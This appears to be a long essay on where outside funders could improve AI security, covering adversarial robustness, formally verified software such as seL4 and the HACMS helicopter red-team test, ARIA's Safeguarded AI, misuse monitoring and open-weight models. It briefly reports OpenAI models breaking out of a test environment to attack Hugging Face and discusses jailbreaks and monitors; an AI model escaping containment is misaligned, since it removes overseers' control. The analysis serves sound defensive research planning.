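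Some of the methods also carried over to commercial products. OpenAI trains its browser agent on the attacks that succeed against it, which is a looser form of adversarial training, and Anthropic trains its safeguard classifiers on artificial examples that imitate known jailbreaks. Neither company can limit what its attackers may do as precisely as Mądry did with S, his set of allowed perturbations, so neither gets anything like his guarantee.

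### Money, definition or difficulty

A lack of money is the least convincing explanation for why there is still no robust classifier. FAR.AI already considered the field crowded in 2023, and by then the CIFAR-10 score was rising more slowly even though researchers were using far more data and computing power. The strongest counterevidence is that Bartoldson and colleagues found waste in earlier work, so better-planned spending might have brought the same results sooner. A funder who believes that money is the obstacle should first pay for a scaling study like the one at Lawrence Livermore, which showed that raising the score by another three points was affordable but raising it by twenty was not.

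The definition of the problem deserves more of the blame. It made some test images impossible to classify correctly and described an attacker whom practitioners did not fear. It also left out most of what a real defender can do, because the classifier had to answer every query from anyone, without limit. A company can refuse to answer, limit attempts or close the account, and Greenblatt's monitoring plan relies on such measures.

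This suggests that a funder should settle who the attacker is, and who would use a solution, before paying for years of work on it. But realistic problems can lack clear limits, which makes them almost impossible to measure. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers state in each paper whether they aim to expose a real weakness or to advance the science, and that they keep scientific work to small, formal problems. FAR.AI suggests working on realistic attackers, systems such as language models, and limited guarantees, such as a promise that a system will never make a catastrophic mistake even if it makes many small ones.

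Adversarial examples remain a hard problem even after researchers correct the test. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity in 2014, while *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to the way networks pack many concepts into the same numbers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) is pessimistic, as its title suggests. Human vision shows that a robust classifier is possible, though people also misjudge some altered pictures when they have to answer quickly.

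FAR.AI offers cryptography as a hopeful comparison. Codebreakers broke one cipher after another for decades, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, remains unbroken so far. The comparison is only partly reassuring because cryptographers can choose any scrambling procedure that is hard to reverse, while a classifier has to match human judgement about what a picture shows, which nobody can write as a formula. FAR.AI gave a 35% chance that nobody will ever solve adversarial robustness, even by its lenient definition.

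If difficulty is the main obstacle, a funder should put less money into making the model unbreakable and more into systems that stay safe when someone breaks the model. A breakthrough would still be very valuable, so it makes sense to keep funding a few unusual approaches, but not more variations on adversarial training.

Under any of these explanations, attacking other people's defences took little labour for what it achieved. Six people wrote the 2018 and 2020 papers that together broke twenty published defences. The inventor of a defence gains little from such work, but it spares everyone else from building on a defence that doesn't hold. Attacks can't supply a working defence, though, and after more than a decade of them the leading method on CIFAR-10 is still a refined version of Mądry's.

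## High-assurance software as a precedent

Engineers can state exactly what some programs should do and then prove that they do it, though nobody can write a formula for what a picture shows. The US government began paying for such provable software in the 1970s because its armed forces needed computers that could withstand spies. Ordinary buyers were content with much less, so this history tests fairly directly premise 4, that outside money can close part of the gap.

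The armed forces wanted *multilevel security*, which lets people with different clearances share a computer without seeing each other's secrets. For example, an Air Force centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearance to work on a machine that also held Top Secret data. In 1972 a panel of experts estimated that the lack of such systems cost $100 million a year. Lipner (2015), who took part in much of this history, reports in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that by the late 1970s ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was helping to fund at least four secure operating systems. Government contractors built them, but nobody had worked out how to get the results into the products that computer companies sold.

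The Defense Department then changed its approach. It would publish criteria and grade commercial products against them, and it expected customers to want the products with high grades.

### The Orange Book

The criteria appeared in 1983, were revised in 1985, and got their nickname from the colour of the cover. Lipner's figures for completed evaluations show how high a rating companies' products achieved.

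| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and records of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | A carefully structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse fully | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design is secure | 4 |

Systems rated B1 or higher enforce secrecy regardless of what their users want. A colonel can't copy a Top Secret file into a folder that a clerk with Secret clearance can read, even if the colonel owns the file.

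A1 requires the same features as B3, so a buyer who chooses A1 pays extra only for assurance. Developers describe the security policy and the system's design mathematically, and prove that the design obeys the policy. They don't have to prove that the code matches the design. Early drafts had a class A2 that required this proof, but the published version discussed it only as a future possibility.

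The officials behind the Orange Book expected companies to start at C2 and move up as the market grew. Instead, 60 of the 76 evaluations were at C2 or B1, counting repeat evaluations of the same products. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a consultancy rather than keep marketing it.

Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, aimed for A1 with its VAX security kernel. The kernel was a *virtual machine monitor*, a layer of software that lets several operating systems share one computer while keeping them apart. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) looks back at its design. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990, before it went on sale, and Lipner's history attributes the cancellation to an insufficient market. The kernel's builders, including Paul Karger, also blamed late delivery, missing features and export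 limits.

A company aiming for A1 has to put each new feature through the same proofs and reviews, so its product falls behind ordinary ones, and even security-conscious buyers may prefer the newer system. Export rules then remove some of the remaining customers. The US government classed even some automated theorem provers, programs that help construct proofs, as auxiliary military equipment. A company that built what the Pentagon had asked for therefore couldn't freely sell it abroad to recover the cost.

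### When the government did create demand

A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Companies had completed 20 evaluations across all classes by the end of 1990, and completed another 56 over the next eight years. Lipner's figures suggest that the policy worked, partly because most companies had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so agencies could buy little else. But no company started developing a new system for B2 or above.

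Even at C2, it's doubtful how much the policy improved security. In the late 1990s, outsiders began to publish flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products turned out to hold up no better under attack than others. To satisfy evaluators, companies had often written extensive design documents that their own engineers didn't use.

The lack of demand for the higher classes is also weaker evidence for premise 2 than it seems, because under the Orange Book buyers could not get A1's level of proof without also getting enforced secrecy labels. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried these labels on military email, the system was almost unusable, and commercial customers had no use for them. Some buyers may have been willing to pay for stronger security but not for the labels.

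The international Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book in the late 1990s, avoid this problem by separating what a product claims to do from how carefully evaluators check the claim. They grade this checking on seven *evaluation assurance levels*. At EAL1, evaluators test whether the product works as its maker describes. EAL2 and EAL3 add information about its design and development, and EAL4 adds a closer review that includes some source code. EAL5 and EAL6 require partly mathematical descriptions of the design, while EAL7 requires a formally verified design, much like A1. The Common Criteria describe EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economic for an existing product line, roughly as premise 1 would predict.

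A high evaluation assurance level (EAL) doesn't show that the security claim was worth checking. Windows 2000 earned EAL4 in 2002 after evaluators carefully confirmed a product-grade claim, based on requirements that assumed users weren't hostile and attacks would be casual or accidental.

In 2014 the American branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems improved security too little to justify their cost. Its evaluations now test only narrowly specified features.

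### What a proof of software establishes

The most famous proof of a working system is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory and devices each program can use. Heiser and Elphinstone, researchers at the Australian institute NICTA, describe seL4 as the first operating-system kernel with a complete formal verification of its implementation. seL4 therefore has the kind of proof that class A2 would have required.

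The researchers specified how the kernel should respond to every request and proved that its C code never does anything else. A proof covers every case, whereas a test checks only one at a time. For example, a function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a few lines of algebra can cover them all. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that the proof rules out whole classes of bugs, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

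A proof that software is correct holds only if its assumptions are true. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which turns C into machine instructions), the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language all worked correctly. A verified compiler such as CompCert can remove the need to assume that the compiler works. The specification may also be wrong. If it allows any program to read the keyboard, software that lets every program do so can still be proved correct.

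Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 how much work the kernel and its proof took. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and took 2.2 person-years to write. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could use. They estimated that a second kernel with a similar proof would take eight person-years in total, compared with four for an ordinary kernel of the same size. The table converts these figures to a cost per line, assuming that a person-year costs $200,000.

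| | Person-years | Cost per line of C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary development (estimate) | 4 | $92 |
| A second verified kernel (estimate) | 8 | $184 |
| seL4, including the new tools | 22 | $510 |

Doubling the cost seems worthwhile for a kernel that protects everything else on a machine. Klein and colleagues also cited an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for EAL6, which requires much more paperwork but gives weaker evidence about the code. However, the eight-year figure is a forecast by the method's inventors, and it applies only to small programs. The kernel-specific proof for seL4 took 11 person-years. At the same effort per line, a system of ten million lines would take about 12,600 person-years to verify, or over 14 million if the effort grew with the square of the program's length.

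### The helicopter test

DARPA, as ARPA is now called, tested these methods against professional attackers in its HACMS programme. Researchers developed their techniques on a hobbyist's quadcopter, and engineers then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The project to secure these aircraft cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

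DARPA (2025) reports that the team used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, an account by seL4's developers, explains that the remaining, less critical code on the quadcopter's main computer ran inside a copy of Linux. The critical parts ran separately on seL4, which isolated them from Linux. The team could therefore leave much ordinary, probably buggy software in place.

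The red team easily took control of the original helicopter's flight computer. Fisher notes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the attackers had all the relevant documentation and source code. After the engineers rebuilt the software, the red team got six weeks to break in again and failed. DARPA then gave the team access to the section that ran the camera, but it couldn't get any further. At the end of the programme, the red team attacked the helicopter in flight with two test pilots aboard, and failed again.

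This comes close to an adversarial-grade result because DARPA specified what the attackers knew, how long they had and where they could start. A six-week test by one team is modest evidence on its own, but the proof that seL4 keeps its sections apart also covers attacks the team never thought of. DARPA's statement that nobody has hacked the system since adds little, because few outsiders can have had the chance. The guarantees were also narrower than "unhackable" suggests. For example, *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the protection for incoming messages guarded only against malformed ones.

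### Companies that pay for proof

Some companies have paid for formal methods without a government asking them to. In 1994 Intel took a $475 million charge over a Pentium processor that got some divisions wrong, and it later used formal proof heavily to check its arithmetic circuits. Amazon's engineers reported in 2015 that mathematical models of their cloud services had exposed serious design flaws that other methods missed. Mozilla began adding verified cryptographic code to Firefox in 2017.

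So companies, as well as governments, pay for this kind of assurance. But these companies were mostly protecting themselves from expensive failures, as premise 1 predicts, and they concentrated on small components with a great many users. A proof that costs as much as seL4's comes to about four cents per device when spread over 100 million devices. Spread over 200 customers, a small market like the one for Digital's kernel, it comes to $20,000 each.

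seL4 itself has found some industrial users. Collins Aerospace (2025) describes adding it to an existing system without changing that system's source code. One of the company's predecessors, Rockwell Collins, had worked on HACMS, which suggests that public research money can create later commercial use. Aerospace is a favourable case, though, because its customers include armed forces and its regulators already demand evidence of safety.

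### A chatbot without a specification

seL4's developers could define a forbidden memory access exactly. The rule "give no dangerous help" has no such definition, since the same answer about growing a virus can help a vaccine researcher or a weapon-builder. A computer can't check a proof about "dangerous help" until somebody turns the phrase into mathematics, and a simple substitute, such as a list of banned words, would prove something that nobody cares about.

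The software around a model is a much better candidate. An engineer can specify exactly which files an agent may open, or which data may leave a company's network. CaMeL, the defence against prompt injection that tracks where data came from, already enforces such rules. Engineers could treat the model like the helicopter's camera system, assuming an attacker already controls it and proving that nothing inside its section can reach the rest of the system.

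A verified test environment might have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking out and attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. It would have helped less in September, when a configuration error gave a model internet access, unless the proof also covered the configuration. Containment also can't stop a model from giving its user dangerous information.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to what an AI system does in the world. In their design, a *world model* describes mathematically how actions affect the environment, a *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right.

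Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. The world model contains equations for power lines, generators and demand, and the specification limits the chance of a blackout to one in 100,000 a day. The AI proposes a schedule together with a proof that it stays within the limit. If the proof fails, a simpler backup controller takes over. Nobody has to understand or trust the AI that produced the schedule, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

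The most serious objection is that the proof applies to the world model, not the world itself. A real grid has faulty sensors, storms and saboteurs, and a proof based on equations that leave them out could give false confidence. Supporters can reply that the world model may include wide margins of uncertainty, and that a monitor can alert operators when observations stop matching it. This is a good reply for a power grid, where engineers have reliable equations, but a poor one for a chatbot answering questions about pathogens, because the world model would have to predict what the reader does next and whether the biology would work.

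A second difficulty is commercial, because a system with a guarantee for one task has to compete with general models that can attempt almost anything. If one company accepts the restrictions and its rivals don't, it may lose customers.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue this idea, with Dalrymple as its director. The programme originally aimed to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs. Nora Ammann, who now directs it, has turned it towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In the programme's thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she acknowledges that such an agreement in time has become less likely, and explains that ARIA also gave up its hypothesis that developers might not make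 high-risk AI openly available.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled machine-learning research for which it had set aside £18 million. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected many of the capabilities "to come online soon by default". The agency moved the money into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. This is a rare public example of a funder withdrawing because it expected industry to do the work anyway, which is the displacement that premise 4 has to avoid. Dalrymple also hopes AI companies will train their models on the new tools, in which case public money would make private research more useful instead of replacing it.

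Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA now wants teams to build security-critical software, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, in eight-week cycles. A central red team will attack each result. An earlier call for such teams closed in July 2026, and ARIA had not announced the winners by early December. The programme will end in 2027 and has not yet produced a demonstration that could be compared with the helicopter.

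### What AI has done to the price of proof

Writing proofs suits AI systems unusually well because a small, trusted program can check every step. The checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake, whereas ordinary code written by a model can pass its tests and still have a bug. The agency justifies its programme by arguing that AI can overcome the poor scaling that has confined formal methods to small programs.

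If AI had done nine-tenths of the 11 person-years of proof work specific to seL4, the kernel and its proof would have taken about 3.3 person-years of human work, less than the four that Klein and colleagues estimated for an ordinary kernel with no proof. Computing would add to the cost, but a company would no longer need an unusual customer to justify the work.

By the end of 2026, no one had published a good measurement of whether this had happened. In its calls, ARIA describes practical, AI-enabled proof as a hypothesis to test. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken human engineers between two and 17 weeks. But the experiment measured programming, which is a different task from proving such a program correct. A useful trial would have AI systems verify several programs of increasing size and record the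 human hours, the computing costs and any flaws a red team later found.

Easily produced proofs would also make specifications the weakest point. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to read. If a careful reviewer needs a month to understand a specification, the review will still take a month even with a thousand AI agents writing proofs. An attacker, or a badly trained model, could then do more damage by slipping a loophole into the specification than by trying to fake a proof.

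### Research grants and guaranteed buyers

Research funding and guaranteed purchases solve different problems. Digital had most of a product but too few customers, and more research money wouldn't have solved that. With HACMS, nobody knew whether a formally verified helicopter would work, and a promise to buy a hundred of them wouldn't have settled the question.

Suppose a secure product costs $30 million to build and verify, and the company expects 40 customers to pay $250,000 extra for it. That brings in $10 million, so the company would lose $20 million and doesn't start. A funder can help in two ways:

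- It can pay for research that lowers the cost of proof. If the cost falls to $10 million, this company and any similar one can break even.
- It can promise to buy 80 more copies at the same price. This costs $20 million, but only if the company delivers.

The promise protects the funder from paying for a failure, but it works only when companies already have a good idea of how to succeed. With a 25% chance of success, a company would expect to earn $7.5 million from a $30 million investment and would refuse, so research has to come first. But if the method already works, further research grants may only produce more prototypes that nobody buys.

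The American government paid for research in the 1970s and then set a standard whose top class had few buyers, even within government. It did require agencies to buy products certified at a lower class, C2, and companies supplied them within a few years. But the rule required only a certificate, and the certified products were no harder for attackers to break. A buyer who wants resistance to attack would do better to make payment depend on the result of a test attack, such as whether a red team with the source code fails to break in within six weeks.

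The buyer also has to be large enough to influence its suppliers. Lipner concludes that the US government was too small a market to change how companies built their products, even though it was then one of the computer industry's most important customers. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* reports that in December 2026 the British government awarded the first contracts under a £180 million scheme that makes it an early customer for AI start-ups. One winner will help the armed forces run AI on the front line and the other aims to make computing cheaper, so neither contract is mainly for assurance. A sum like that could support a small company that builds a verified container for AI agents, but it would hardly influence how a trillion-dollar company trains its models.

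## What outside funders could add

A foundation or government can't assume that its money will help just because firms stop short of the adversarial-grade standard. Four things have to be true:

1. Firms would not do the same work soon anyway.
2. Outsiders can do it without a company's live traffic or privileged access to its models.
3. Somebody in a position to use the result would adopt it.
4. The money adds to what firms spend on safety and does not replace it.

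A grant can pay for something no firm was planning and still replace a firm's spending. For example, a foundation might fund a monitoring tool that a company would never have built. If the company then moves two engineers from its own monitoring team to a new product, the foundation has partly paid for that product.

### Years gained, with invented figures

Suppose a funder is choosing between two projects that cost the same. The product-grade project would help agents notice their own mistakes, and the adversarial-grade project would help a model withstand well-funded attackers. Without a grant, there is a chance *q* that a firm does the work itself after *t* years. If no firm does it, the funder counts the gain as ten years, since planning further ahead makes little sense in this field. A grant that produced the result at once would bring it forward by an average of

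years gained = q·t + (1 − q)·10.

The figures in this example are invented. For the product-grade project, q is 0.9 and t is 1, so the grant gains 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 years. For the adversarial-grade project, q is 0.3 and t is 3, so it gains 0.9 + 7 = 7.9 years, about four times as much.

But a result has no value if nobody uses it. If the chance of adoption is 90% for the product-grade project and 20% for the adversarial-grade one, their values become 1.71 and 1.58, and the adversarial-grade project loses its advantage. It needs an adoption chance of about 22% to match the product-grade project.

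| Assumptions | Product-grade | Adversarial-grade |
|---|---|---|
| Certain adoption | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| Adoption chances of 0.9 and 0.2 | 1.71 | 1.58 |
| The same, but the funder counts only five years ahead | 1.26 | 0.88 |
| The same, with ten years, but the grant takes two years to produce a result | 0.72 | 1.18 |

A shorter horizon favours the product-grade project. The adversarial-grade project looks better if research is slow, because a firm will probably have finished the product-grade work before the grant produces anything. The ranking therefore depends on guesses about the horizon and the speed of research, which a funder can't make very precisely.

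Adoption is also more likely for work that a firm would eventually have done itself. Suppose the adversarial-grade project has a 60% chance of adoption if a firm would have done the work and a 3% chance if no firm would have. The overall chance is still about 20%, but the expected gain falls from 1.58 years to 0.75 because most of the 7.9 years came from cases where no firm would have done the work.

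The formula also gives a year of either kind of safety the same value. A funder who thinks a year of protection against well-funded attackers is worth five times as much should still choose the adversarial-grade project under any of these assumptions.

### Whether firms would do it anyway

In a discussion with Ryan Greenblatt about preventing misuse, Aidan O'Gara argued that adversarial robustness should count as useful safety research. He thought it should make up at most 5% or 10% of the work of safety-focused researchers, and he expected the field to grow until it had more researchers than its few favourite subjects needed. He also said that AI companies seemed to accept that people could make their models misbehave. That no longer describes Anthropic or OpenAI very well, but it still describes developers whose models FAR.AI broke for a few hundred dollars. His case for including robustness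 is sound, but a funder would still need to find out which robustness projects firms are neglecting.

Greenblatt doubted that working on misuse was the best choice for many people who want to do good. He saw serious misuse as a huge threat to AI companies' commercial success, so he thought companies that want to keep their position would probably benefit from investing heavily in prevention. He calculated that weak monitors could catch 99.4% of users who need many dangerous answers. But he was unsure whether companies would adopt the measures he proposed without being pushed.

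The two strongest models in FAR.AI's test support Greenblatt's argument about incentives, but the two weakest count against it. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so commercial fear gives it no reason to count losses beyond that. His argument is a good reason for outside funders not to pay for ordinary safeguards on a leading company's own service, but a weaker reason to ignore developers who have fallen behind or harms much larger than any company could pay for.

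In September 2026, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who fund AI safety, made a more general case against work close to firms' incentives. The argument starts from a version of premise 1. If an outsider does safety work that a company would have paid for, the company can spend the savings on making its models more capable. *When is AI safety research harmful* similarly argues that highly theoretical research plausibly would not happen otherwise, while empirical research makes less difference.

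The worked example of a firm choosing its security budget shows how strong this effect could be. On its own, the firm spends $9 million, which leaves a 5% chance of a breach. If a foundation pays for $5 million of exactly the same protection, the firm does best to cut its own spending to $4 million, and the chance of a breach stays at 5%.

The risk starts to fall only once the foundation has paid $9 million and the firm has no spending left to cut. If the foundation paid the $99 million that is best for society, only the first 9% would replace the firm's money. Displacement is therefore worst for small grants for work a firm was already funding.

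Other kinds of grant have different effects:

- Research that makes each dollar of protection twice as effective would lead the firm to spend $6.6 million instead of $9 million. The chance of a breach would still fall to about 3.5%.
- A public test that raises the loss the firm expects to bear from $200 million to $800 million, perhaps because customers and insurers read the results, would lead it to spend $19 million. The chance would fall to 2.5%, and the firm would pay for the improvement.

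Real firms don't adjust their budgets this precisely, so some money would add to their spending even when the theory predicts it would not. The forum argument is right that a funder should avoid work a company might publish in a few months anyway. But this mostly doesn't apply to adversarial-grade work, which by premise 2 goes beyond what customers pay for. The argument's author makes an exception for ambitious research of this kind.

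The same contributor also argues that safety work that prevents small incidents may remove the pressure to prevent large ones, because visible incidents make companies and governments more careful. The reaction to the Hugging Face attack gives this some support. But small incidents have victims too, and the first clear warning about biological misuse could be an epidemic. A published test is a better source of pressure, because it can show that a model is easy to break before a criminal does. The contributor thinks demonstrations of problems can also raise awareness, but recommends funding policy advocacy and ways to verify treaties ahead of most technical work.

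### What outsiders can reach

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that less than a decade ago a university could afford to train a language model on a handful of graphics chips. Safety research has since moved towards AI companies and non-profits with more money than universities. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. It adds that AI companies have no comparative advantage in "many kinds of useful inquiry".

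Some work, such as a new safeguard classifier, is hard to finish from outside an AI company. Anthropic measured false refusals on a month of live traffic, and a researcher without such traffic can only guess how often a classifier would wrongly refuse real customers' requests. The linear probe in Anthropic's newest system also needs the model's internal activations, which customers can't see. Outsiders can test linear probes on models with downloadable weights, but a company would still have to repeat the work on its own model.

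Simulations could partly replace live traffic. O'Gara suggested building a mock company with a trillion queries, of which 100 are malicious. Each query might include a customer's identity, and researchers would have a budget for human checks that reveal whether a query is malicious. If a monitor flagged one harmless query in a thousand, staff would have to read a billion of them. At 15 seconds each and $5 an hour, this would cost about $21 million. A monitor with a tenth as many false alarms would save almost $19 million. A shared simulation like this would let outsiders compare whole monitoring systems, though real customers would surely do things it left out.

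Attacks are much easier to study from outside because anyone can buy access to the product. FAR.AI needed no privileged access to rank four companies' models. But a firm that bans suspicious accounts may also ban the testers, so a funder should get the firm's permission for the testing where it can.

### If attackers can download a model

A more basic objection applies even to research that firms would adopt. In a working draft, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) argues that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users". He accepts that safeguards on hosted models, which run on the developer's own computers, are modestly effective. But a skilled attacker can download an open-weight model, run it without filters and train away its refusals with little loss of ability. Nobody can recall a model after its release, and uncensored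 versions of popular models are already easy to find. He therefore wants policy makers to concentrate on the harm that results from misuse.

This objection is right about anything open models can already do well. If a downloadable model can write a convincing phishing email, a stronger filter on ChatGPT won't stop a determined fraudster from getting one. But the most capable models are still closed, so safeguards on them can delay access to new abilities.

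The UK's AI Security Institute has measured that delay for cyberattacks. It found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. It is short and seems to be shrinking, but it recurs each time a closed model gains a new ability.

Defenders can do a lot with four months of early access to a model. Rescorla reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, whose maker, Mozilla, had early access. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while Mozilla was still fixing them. Many organisations take much longer to install a fix, so a four-month delay protects a browser better than it protects a hospital's old equipment.

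Rescorla acknowledges that attackers who use open models have to supply their own computing power and accept somewhat weaker results. These obstacles may deter very few professional criminals, but they could deter some of the novices whom biological safeguards are meant to stop. Open models may also lag by a different amount in biology than in cyberattacks.

His argument does reduce what a funder should pay for research on hosted models. If better safeguards delay each dangerous ability by six months, the funder should value that research as six months of protection, not as a permanent solution. The argument also makes work on open models and outside defences more valuable, because that work still helps after an attacker leaves the hosted service.

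### What funders have backed so far

In its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) starred jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment as a topic it was especially eager to fund. Within that topic, it preferred work on inputs that accidentally lead a model to misbehave over work on attackers' deliberate instructions. It wanted cases where a model skilfully pursues a forbidden goal. It excluded hallucinations and honest mistakes because it expected developers to reduce these as models improved, so in effect it was trying to leave product-grade work to the firms.

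The AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that its Alignment Project had £27 million in funding and had chosen 60 projects. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers, so the money does not all come from outside the industry. OpenAI's contribution lets the project fund more proposals that experts had already reviewed, and the company says it does not influence which ones are selected. Companies will evidently pay for some research that doesn't fit their own plans, at least in amounts that are small for them.

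Much larger sums are now available. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026, received a $160 million commitment from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it the funder's biggest technical AI safety grant yet. The grant is, by its account, about four times what Elon Musk donated to OpenAI when it launched as a non-profit. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution expects more philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. Grants of this size weaken the objection that non-profit funding is too small to matter.

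The Alignment Project and Resolution focus mainly on making AI systems act as people intend, not on making them resist malicious users, so their growth doesn't show that adversarial-grade work has enough funding.

### Five uses of the money compared

In *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest call on governments and philanthropists to fill those gaps. The four conditions help show which ones are worth filling.

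| Use of money | Would firms do it soon? | Can outsiders do it? | Who has to adopt it? | Risk of replacing firms' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring what attacks cost | Privately, but seldom in comparable form | Mostly | Buyers, insurers and governments | Low |
| Free defences for lagging developers | The leaders already have | Partly | The lagging developers | High if they are rich |
| Methods too costly to ship today | Probably not | On open models | Leading firms | Low |
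| Safer open-weight models | Some might | Yes | Every developer of capable open models | Fairly low |
| Protection outside the model | Only in part | Yes | Hospitals, laboratories and software maintainers | Low |

Measuring the cost of attacks is probably the best use of a modest grant. Firms test their own models, but their results are hard to compare, and a company has little reason to publish a test on which a rival does better. Grant-funded results can also be useful without the company's agreement, because a customer such as a bank can read them before signing a contract.

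Funders could also afford this work. Ten experts working for three months at $200 an hour would cost about $1 million. Testing four companies' main models twice a year would cost about $8 million annually, which is 5% of Resolution's grant. The main danger is that criminals could learn the testers' methods. Testers can reduce this risk by publishing how much an attack cost and telling only the affected developers how it worked.

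A funder could pay for tested classifiers, training data and monitoring software that anyone could use for free. Helping lagging developers this way is appealing because attackers can choose the weakest model. But FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires only defences that are already public, so a lack of knowledge can't be the only reason developers fall short of it. A large company that hasn't bothered to build these defences may not bother to install free ones, and if it did, the funding would mostly save the company money.

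The money would do more good if it went to small developers and to companies that host other people's open models, since some of them can't afford a safeguards team. A free classifier would also make it harder for a careless firm to argue in court that precautions were too expensive. But attackers could download it too and practise against it, so developers would need to retrain it on private examples or combine it with monitoring that attackers can't see.

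Methods that cost too much to ship meet the first condition best. Delaney and colleagues named three fields that might progress slowly without outside help: safety by design, interactions between several AI systems, and *model organisms*, which are models that researchers make misbehave to test remedies. Safety by design, which includes formal proofs about a system's behaviour, accounted for only two of the 80 company papers they counted. They also recommended backing different approaches from those the companies favour, so that one mistaken assumption doesn't defeat every defence.

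Open Philanthropy made such a bet when it starred alternatives to adversarial training. It asked for methods that make a single model safer in the worst case, without relying on a separate filter to catch its mistakes. In *latent adversarial training*, for example, researchers change the numbers inside the model until it misbehaves, then train it to behave despite the change. This avoids the slow search for jailbreaks, the words that make a model misbehave, but some of the changes may correspond to nothing a user could type.

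Companies are less likely to adopt expensive methods, but costs can fall quickly once a company wants one, as the roughly 29-fold saving in Anthropic's classifiers shows. Outside funders should therefore concentrate on showing whether a method works at all, preferably by having an independent team attack it, and leave most of the cost-cutting to firms. If a method works but no one buys it, a promise to buy it will help more than another research grant.

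Work on open-weight models has the opposite pattern, since access is easy and adoption is extremely demanding. *Robust unlearning* means removing dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that even someone with the weights can't recover it. Open Philanthropy reported in 2025 that existing methods "utterly fail" to do this. A developer could instead leave dangerous biology out of the training data, as Greenblatt proposed, though the model would then be less useful to biologists.

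Even a method that worked would not protect models already on people's computers, and attackers need only one capable model without the protection. If five developers each independently had an 80% chance of adopting it, the chance that all five would do so is about 33%. A funder should therefore treat this research as a long shot that could be very valuable. It would be more valuable if governments or developers made the protection a condition of release.

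Protection outside the model avoids this weakness because it works whichever model the attacker uses. Rescorla gives priority to the software in hospitals, transport, power and water, and to widely used open-source programs that no large company looks after. Many maintainers of these programs have too little money for security. To protect against biological and chemical weapons, he suggests restricting precursor materials and detecting suspicious orders, including those for dangerous genetic material. AI companies have only a weak reason to pay for such work, since it also protects people from their rivals' models.

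Governments have begun to spend much more on security. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* reports that the British government's October 2026 plan includes £70 million for a centre on software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. A philanthropist should therefore look for projects this money doesn't reach, such as a small open-source project that hospitals in many countries depend on.

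AI may also make some of these repairs cheaper. Rescorla says developers used Anthropic's Fable model to translate Bun, a tool for running web software, into a language that prevents many memory errors. The work took less than two weeks. But he considers it an open question whether such rewrites improve security, because people can't carefully review so much new code. A funder could pay for several rewrites, hire independent teams to attack the old and new versions, and publish the results before offering to fund more.
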